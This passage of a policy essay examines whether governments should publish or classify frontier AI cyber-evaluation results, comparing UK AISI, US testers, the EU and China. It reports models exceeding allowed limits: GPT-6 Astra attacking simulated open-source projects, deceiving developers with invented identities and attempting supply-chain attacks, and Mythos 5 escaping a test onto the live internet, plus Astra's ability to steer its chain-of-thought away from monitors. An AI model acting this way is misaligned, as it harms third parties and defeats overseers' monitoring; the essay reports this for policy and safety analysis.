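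A developer in a hurry would prefer a low score on the NSA's benchmark, because a high one brings a delay and a list of approved customers. If Lindgate knew that the threshold was 60 per cent, it could submit its model with poor tools and score 58. This is a fair argument for keeping the exact threshold secret, or for having the NSA do its own elicitation, but a weak one for hiding the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that wanted to avoid it could decline to take part.

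The second reply is that findings about cyber capabilities help attackers, but how much they help depends on the kind of finding. A list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers immediately, and a description of how the NSA got the most out of a model would help some of them. A statement that a model crossed the threshold would mainly help them choose which model to try. They cannot use that model before release unless they steal it, and after release the developer has often announced much the same thing itself, as OpenAI did when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level. The Homeland Security Newswire article accepts that officials should hold back details an attacker could use, but asks them to publish the definitions and criteria.

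Some evidence supports the third reply, that companies share more in confidence. When the government launched GOLD EAGLE, a senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the protections in the 2015 cybersecurity law expire. Companies evidently care whether what they report can end up in a lawsuit or a newspaper. A developer lending the government an unreleased model, with weaker safeguards than the public version, has even more reason to insist on confidentiality.

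CAISI's history suggests, however, that companies can tolerate considerable publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with it while it published assessments, and OpenAI wanted it to have more power. Protect Democracy also points to the Hugging Face break-in. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, had published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Researchers working on fixes could read both the report and the analysis, but could not find out whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

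Protecting information that companies share in confidence is a good reason to withhold many of the 46 pages about trusted partners. That reason doesn't apply to the seven-page framework, which sets out what the government asks of companies and not what they told it in confidence.

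## One model tested by several governments

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, while the White House was still withholding its rules for reviewing new AI models. UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, had already tested the model, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings on launch day. By December the institute had published two more reports on Astra. American officials probably tested it too, but no US agency appears to have published anything about what it can do.

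### What the testers could see

AISI tested Astra before its release, with the filters that block dangerous cyber requests switched off. AISI could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before it answers.

One set of tests examined whether a supervisor could rely on those notes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI gave Astra competition maths problems and did not let it write out any working. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that rate only on problems that take under four minutes. When told to control what its notes contained, Astra followed the instruction 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. A model with both skills could plan something harmful without leaving a written trace. AISI did not test whether Astra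 does this, and said that limited testing time had restricted its analysis.

Much less is known about what the US government saw. A personal blog, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says the full version went first to a small group of testers that included the US government. This is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the agreement under which OpenAI already gave models to CAISI. The White House finalised its testing framework in August, according to CBS News, so there would have been time for the full 30-day review described in Trump's order only if it began in the first days of that month. It is unclear whether that review took place. White House officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, so no published assessment would be expected either way.

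### The September report

Before the launch, AISI also tested whether Astra stays within the limits of a task. The institute gave the model a hard cybersecurity challenge, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and left open what looked like an internet connection. The connection was simulated, with other AI models playing the websites and people that Astra tried to reach.

Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects that had nothing to do with the challenge. It invented identities to deceive their developers and tried to slip harmful code into software that other people would install, which is called a supply-chain attack. AISI reported on 28 September that the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and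 zero for the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's launch-day summary had given a lower figure of 12 per cent (60 of 499 runs). AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, so the two rates may come from different sets of runs. In the earlier set, the behaviour appeared in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

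A criminal gains little from these rates, but a company that runs Astra as an agent learns from them to state a task's limits explicitly and not to let automatic messages answer the model's questions. If the British government had classified the result, the company would have had to learn this by accident.

AISI's main doubt about its result was that Astra often suspected the environment was a simulation and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only in environments it recognizes as simulated, the finding is much less worrying. Outsiders can weigh this objection because AISI published it along with the rates.

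### Test runs on the live internet

A month earlier, AISI had reported a failure of its own. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a cyber challenge in which AI agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. OpenAI says AISI enabled live internet access so the agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. It had also switched off the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not.

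Some agents left the simulation anyway. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs of two challenges. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* says these happened in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of the 19 instances.

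AISI said it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. It published its findings during the investigation because, it said, the behaviour was ["possible, sustained, and new"]. In October it described changes to its test security and published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

An agency with a secret testing programme could have withheld this case. Publishing it helped with the next round of tests, because AISI based its new test for Astra on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects, probably including this one.

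### A harder test in December

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of an administrator in a fictional company's research department. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no route to the target planted by its designers, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

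Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20, so the result does not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

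AISI had expected the test to last much longer. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said the models passed it the first time the institute tried them. The result calls for caution because the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a router error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start.

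The Prime Minister received the results before publication. When AISI released them, the NCSC told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, deal with vulnerabilities within hours and take old systems offline if they can't be patched. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that the advice was not new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test result gave managers a reason to act on it sooner. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which had kept its discovery of public-key encryption secret for more than two decades. The AISI results concerned a model that a private company was selling abroad, and most of the people who had to respond to them worked outside government.

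### Four testers and their powers

The bodies that might examine Astra have very different legal powers, and the one that has disclosed the most to the public cannot compel a company to do anything.

| Tester | Can it compel a developer? | Who can restrict what it publishes? | Published findings on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the NSA | No, under the June 2026 order | The White House, partly through classification | Apparently none |
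| UK AISI | No | Ministers, and developers through agreements | A summary and two reports |
| EU AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | The EU, under the AI Act's confidentiality rules | Apparently none |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services in China | The Chinese government | Apparently none |

AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and its policy is to publish its findings. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the institute's summary of two years of tests would become a regular publication. Britain has its own secrecy laws, and a minister could reverse the publication policy as quickly as the White House reversed CAISI's.

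The European Union relies on legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, access to the model to run its own evaluation. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, also send the office a safety report on each new model of this kind. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so the office may learn a great deal about Astra that it can't publish.

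China requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Products must display their filing numbers, so customers can see that a model passed, but not how well it did or what it can do to a computer network. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, so Astra has presumably never gone through this process. Chinese researchers could still test it through an account in another country.

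When legislators give a regulator the power to demand access, they usually attach confidentiality duties, because companies have no choice about what they hand over. Such a regulator may therefore be no freer to publish than AISI, even though it does not need to stay on good terms with the developer. AISI has to negotiate for access, but OpenAI agreed to let it publish unflattering results.

### When the developer is Chinese

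US testers have also examined models from China, whose government can't classify the testers' findings. In July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. AISI said the two institutes found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Because they could download the weights, the institutes didn't need permission from the developer or the Chinese government. A Chinese secrecy order could have silenced the company's staff, but it would not have bound the British or American institutes.

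The assessment came out a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The order may have allowed exceptions, or the British institute may have been free to publish joint work when its American partner was not. Either way, the US government's testers told readers more about a Chinese model than about Astra. A government that publishes mainly when a rival's model does badly gives people reason to distrust its choice of results, even if each result is accurate.

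AISI's own comparison was less favorable to American companies. It tested two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautioned that the smaller gap does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

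### Why a secrecy order stops at the border

Suppose the NSA tests Lindgate's new model, finds that it can break into a well-defended network and classifies the result. The classification binds American officials and anyone who has signed for access. If AISI then gets the model from Lindgate and finds the same thing, its finding contains no American secret. The NSA can ask AISI not to publish, but it can't prosecute anyone in London for refusing.

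If the NSA shares its result with AISI first, however, Britain would have to protect it, and AISI's staff would need to show that any similar finding of their own came from independent work. The lawyers in the *Progressive* case had a comparable problem after they accepted security clearances. A tester that wants to remain free to publish may therefore prefer not to see an ally's secrets.

As a result, what the world knows about a model depends largely on which competent tester publishes the most. An American hospital that wants an official account of Astra's hacking ability has to read a British one. That is much better than nothing, but AISI chooses its tests to meet British needs and has no reason to answer questions such as whether Astra crosses the NSA's threshold.

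At least where testing is voluntary, companies can also choose which governments test their models. A developer with an embarrassing model might submit it only to a government that promises to keep the results secret. OpenAI did not do this with Astra, and published AISI's criticisms in its own safety report. It may have thought that a credible outside tester would reassure customers. A company under more pressure could decide differently, and the public might not notice that a test had not taken place. The EU leaves less room for this because a company that sells a powerful model there must accept the AI Office's authority.

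Finally, allies may do the same work twice. The computing for the 12 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra probably cost only a few thousand dollars, but expert staff and time with an unreleased model are scarcer. In late 2024 the British and American institutes avoided some duplication by jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Some repetition is useful, however. A second team might have caught the router error in Zero Energy, but only if it could compare its results with AISI's.

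### How secrecy could cross borders

Allied governments could agree to delay publishing their findings, for example until a developer had repaired a fault. They could do so through existing channels. Britain and the United States signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI has since made a similar arrangement with Australia, and a wider network of testing bodies met in Seoul in 2026 to work on common practices. But every government would have to agree to the delay, and the Dutch and American governments treated the bird-flu papers differently. Allies would also have to deal with private testers such as Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra solved 39 per cent of Irregular's hard hacking challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

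Contracts are a better way to restrain those testers. OpenAI can require every early tester, including AISI and Irregular, to stay silent until launch as a condition of early access, wherever the tester is based. It may therefore be able to keep a finding about Astra secret in more countries than the US government can. AISI published its first results on Astra on launch day and its fuller report 25 days later, which is at least consistent with such a condition. But the condition would not bind anyone who tests only the public product.

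The most revealing tests need a version of the model that only the developer can supply, which is the strongest reply to the argument that secrecy stops at the border. AISI obtained both its September and December results with Astra's safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer could not easily repeat those tests, at least until another developer releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

This gives the US government an indirect way to limit what the British government can publish, because it has power over OpenAI, though not over AISI's findings. The June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign person, wherever located, so as worded it would have stopped Anthropic from giving either model to AISI's British staff without a licence. A similar order on Astra before September could have prevented the British report without classifying any of it. OpenAI would also have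 lost a tester that found its model attacking simulated outsiders, and American officials would have had to find the same fault themselves.

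## How long reviews take and how long a model stays current

UK AISI published its fuller report on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI released the model. Few official decisions about secret or controlled information come that quickly. In the United States, an export licence takes about two months on average, and a contractor's Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. The leading AI model typically stays in the lead for about seven weeks.

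### How long official reviews take

Some of these figures are averages. Others are legal limits, which officials may or may not keep to.

| Review | Time | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to classify a contractor's result | 30 days | Legal limit |
| A former CIA employee's manuscript | 30 days | Limit set by an appeals court in 1972 |
| Simple request for Defense Department records | 30.3 days | Mean, fiscal 2024 |
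| Export licence | 62 days | Mean, 2025 |
| Export licence | 90 days | Legal limit for deciding or referring the case to the President |
| Secret clearance, contractor's employee | 197 days | Mean, 2026 |
| Top Secret clearance, contractor's employee | 243 days | Mean, 2026 |
| Request to declassify a document | 1 year | Wait before the requester can appeal against an agency's inaction |

These figures are means, not medians, so a few very slow cases can raise them a lot, and a typical exporter may wait less than 62 days.

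That figure comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, which covers about 30,500 applications processed in 2025. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) said the mean had been only 38 days in 2023 and blamed the bureau's current leadership for the increase. But according to the bureau's report, the mean had already reached 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before that leadership took over.

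The letter's point about applications that officials reportedly hold indefinitely is stronger, because the mean excludes pending applications. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. For chips going to allies such as Canada and Japan, the mean was 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026) reports that officials closed 91 per cent of one common type of application within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks, so Britain is not obviously faster.

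Clearances matter because officials can't discuss a classified test result with an engineer who lacks one, even if she has to fix the model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advise developers to work out which staff will need clearances. According to the latest figures in ClearanceJobs, a Top Secret case takes 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide, a total of 243 days. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, puts the government-wide mean somewhat lower, at 205 days in late 2025.

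All the clearance figures need some caution. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruitment site for cleared workers, cites a government audit that found 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times to be inaccurate. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* estimates that about 80 per cent of the people agencies vet can start work sooner, on a preliminary decision, though they may not yet have access to classified information.

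Getting information released can take the longest. Anyone may ask an agency to declassify a particular document, and if the agency does nothing for a year, the requester can go to an interagency appeals panel, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*. The Defense Department answers simple records requests much faster, but Blutstein (2025), in *Defense Dep't posts annual report*, notes that it also had a backlog of 21,436 requests.

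### The 2026 release calendar

In its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The scores below come from a table that ends in June.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Selected partners | – |
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | 154.6 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Closed | 156.3 |
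| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Open weights | 151.4 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 158.6 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 161.3 |
| 24 April | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Open weights | 149.7 |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | Closed | 154.9 |
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 153.2 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 158.3 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 161.0 |
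| 12 June | Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot | Open weights | 150.1 |
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open weights | 152.7 |
| By July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open weights | – |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | – |

By the end of November OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI's December report covered.

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In a typical case, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, and it had the highest score among models on general sale until GPT-5.5 Pro replaced it exactly seven weeks later.

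The seven-week figure measures competition for the lead, so it understates how long a model matters. Customers keep using a model after a rival passes it, and anyone who has downloaded open weights can keep them permanently. A new model can also take the lead by a margin too small for the scores to measure reliably. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are 0.3 points apart, while Epoch's uncertainty range for each spans more than ten points.

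### A finding that waits 62 days

Suppose Lindgate releases its model, which has the same score as GPT-5.5, on 23 April. It tells an agency that the model wrote working attacks on 31 of 50 programs. Officials ask Lindgate to say nothing while they review the matter, and it agrees. The review takes 62 days, the average for an export licence application, and the officials answer on 24 June.

By then Claude Opus 4.8 has almost the same general score as Lindgate's model. Claude Fable 5 scores higher, although the Commerce Department's order prevents anyone from using it that week. Lindgate may well have a successor on sale, since Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. The best open-weight model with a score, GLM-5.2, is still about six points behind, close to what OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored in December 2025. So if skill at writing attacks roughly follows general ability, Lindgate's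 finding is now true of several companies' products but probably not yet of any model an attacker can download.

If the review takes as long as a contractor's Top Secret clearance, it will end on 22 December, by which time GPT-6 Astra will have been out for more than three months. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. With that lag, one would match Lindgate's April model around late August. With a lag of seven months, the longer end of AISI's estimate for cyber skills, one would match it in late November. In either case, people could run an equally capable model themselves before the agency gave its answer.

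The best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises roughly 2.4 points in 62 days and 9.3 in 243. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are 8.6 points apart. These scores are a rough guide here, since Mythos Preview showed that a model can be unusually good at attacks.

The finding can still cause harm, even though keeping it secret is now much less useful. If the agency's request also kept Lindgate from telling the makers of the 31 programs, those makers need the warning more now than they did in April.

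### From 90 days to 30

Officials faced the same timing problem when they wrote Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily show the government new models. The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave the government access for up to 90 days before a developer released a model to trusted partners. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days, and LaCasse found the two versions otherwise almost identical.

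WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had warned that a 90-day review window was too burdensome for such a fast-changing industry. Sacks reportedly also told Trump that any federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Trump called off the signing of the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in the industry wanted the window cut to 14 days.

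Supporters of a 90-day period are harder to identify. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some of those involved pushed for a mandatory scheme. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives wrote to Trump urging him to sign the order and calling for more oversight. Neither group defends the 90-day figure in the press accounts. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Trump signed once he thought 30 days had enough support from the companies.

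The case for the longer window was reasonable. PPC Land pointed out that a longer window would have given the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency substantial time to probe a model before it reached the market. If officials passed on what they found, and software makers repaired eight of Lindgate's 31 programs a month, they could repair 24 in 90 days but only eight in 30.

Recent release dates illustrate the companies' case. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 back for 90 days from 23 April and Anthropic had not delayed its own models, GPT-5.5 would have come out on 22 July, after both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. With a 30-day delay, it would still have come out before both. If every developer held its models for 90 days, they would all come out later but in the same order. A company would lose its lead only if rivals did not take part. Rivals can stay out of a voluntary scheme, and Chinese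 developers surely would.

A longer window might also have hindered other testers. A source told Axios it was unclear whether a company could share a model with allied countries for their own safety tests during the American review.

### Is slowness a choice?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two models within hours, so a defender of secrecy can argue that slow reviews result from procedure and staffing, which officials could change. This argument has some merit. Export licences took an average of 38 days in 2023 under the same statute, and the department has since lost about a fifth of its staff, according to the Senate letter, so more reviewers would help.

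The government started the June restriction quickly but took 18 days to end it, even though it covered just two models. The other procedures also take longer to lift a restriction than to impose one. An exporter may not ship while the application is pending, and a contractor must protect a result while officials decide whether to classify it. Information therefore stays closed until the review ends, even if officials conclude that it never needed protection.

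Much of the time in an ordinary licence review also goes on steps that the June order left out. Other agencies have 30 days to give their views, and a committee settles disagreements, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. In June, the company didn't even get detailed reasons. Decisions to drop a measure can be just as abrupt. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) complained that the May draft, which had disclaimed any mandatory power, "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls".

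Officials could issue an order first and review afterwards, provided the order expired on a fixed date unless they gave written reasons and a way to challenge them. Under a 14-day limit, the order on Fable 5 would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick began to relax it.

### Knowledge that outlives the model

Some of what evaluators learn stays useful after the model is out of date, so a two-month review of it is easier to defend. Lindgate's model succeeded on 12 programs with simple prompts and on 31 with the company's own tools. If the same tools raise the next model's total from 20 programs to 40, they are worth protecting even after the April model is out of date. The NNSA's secret nuclear questions are also worth protecting after the model they were used to test is out of date.

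Elicitation methods become outdated. Newer models may need less help, as Mythos Preview did, so someone with a stronger model may have no use for last year's tools. But a method will usually stay sensitive for longer than the score it produced, so officials could review the two separately. They could give Lindgate an answer about its score within a week and take two months to review the tools.
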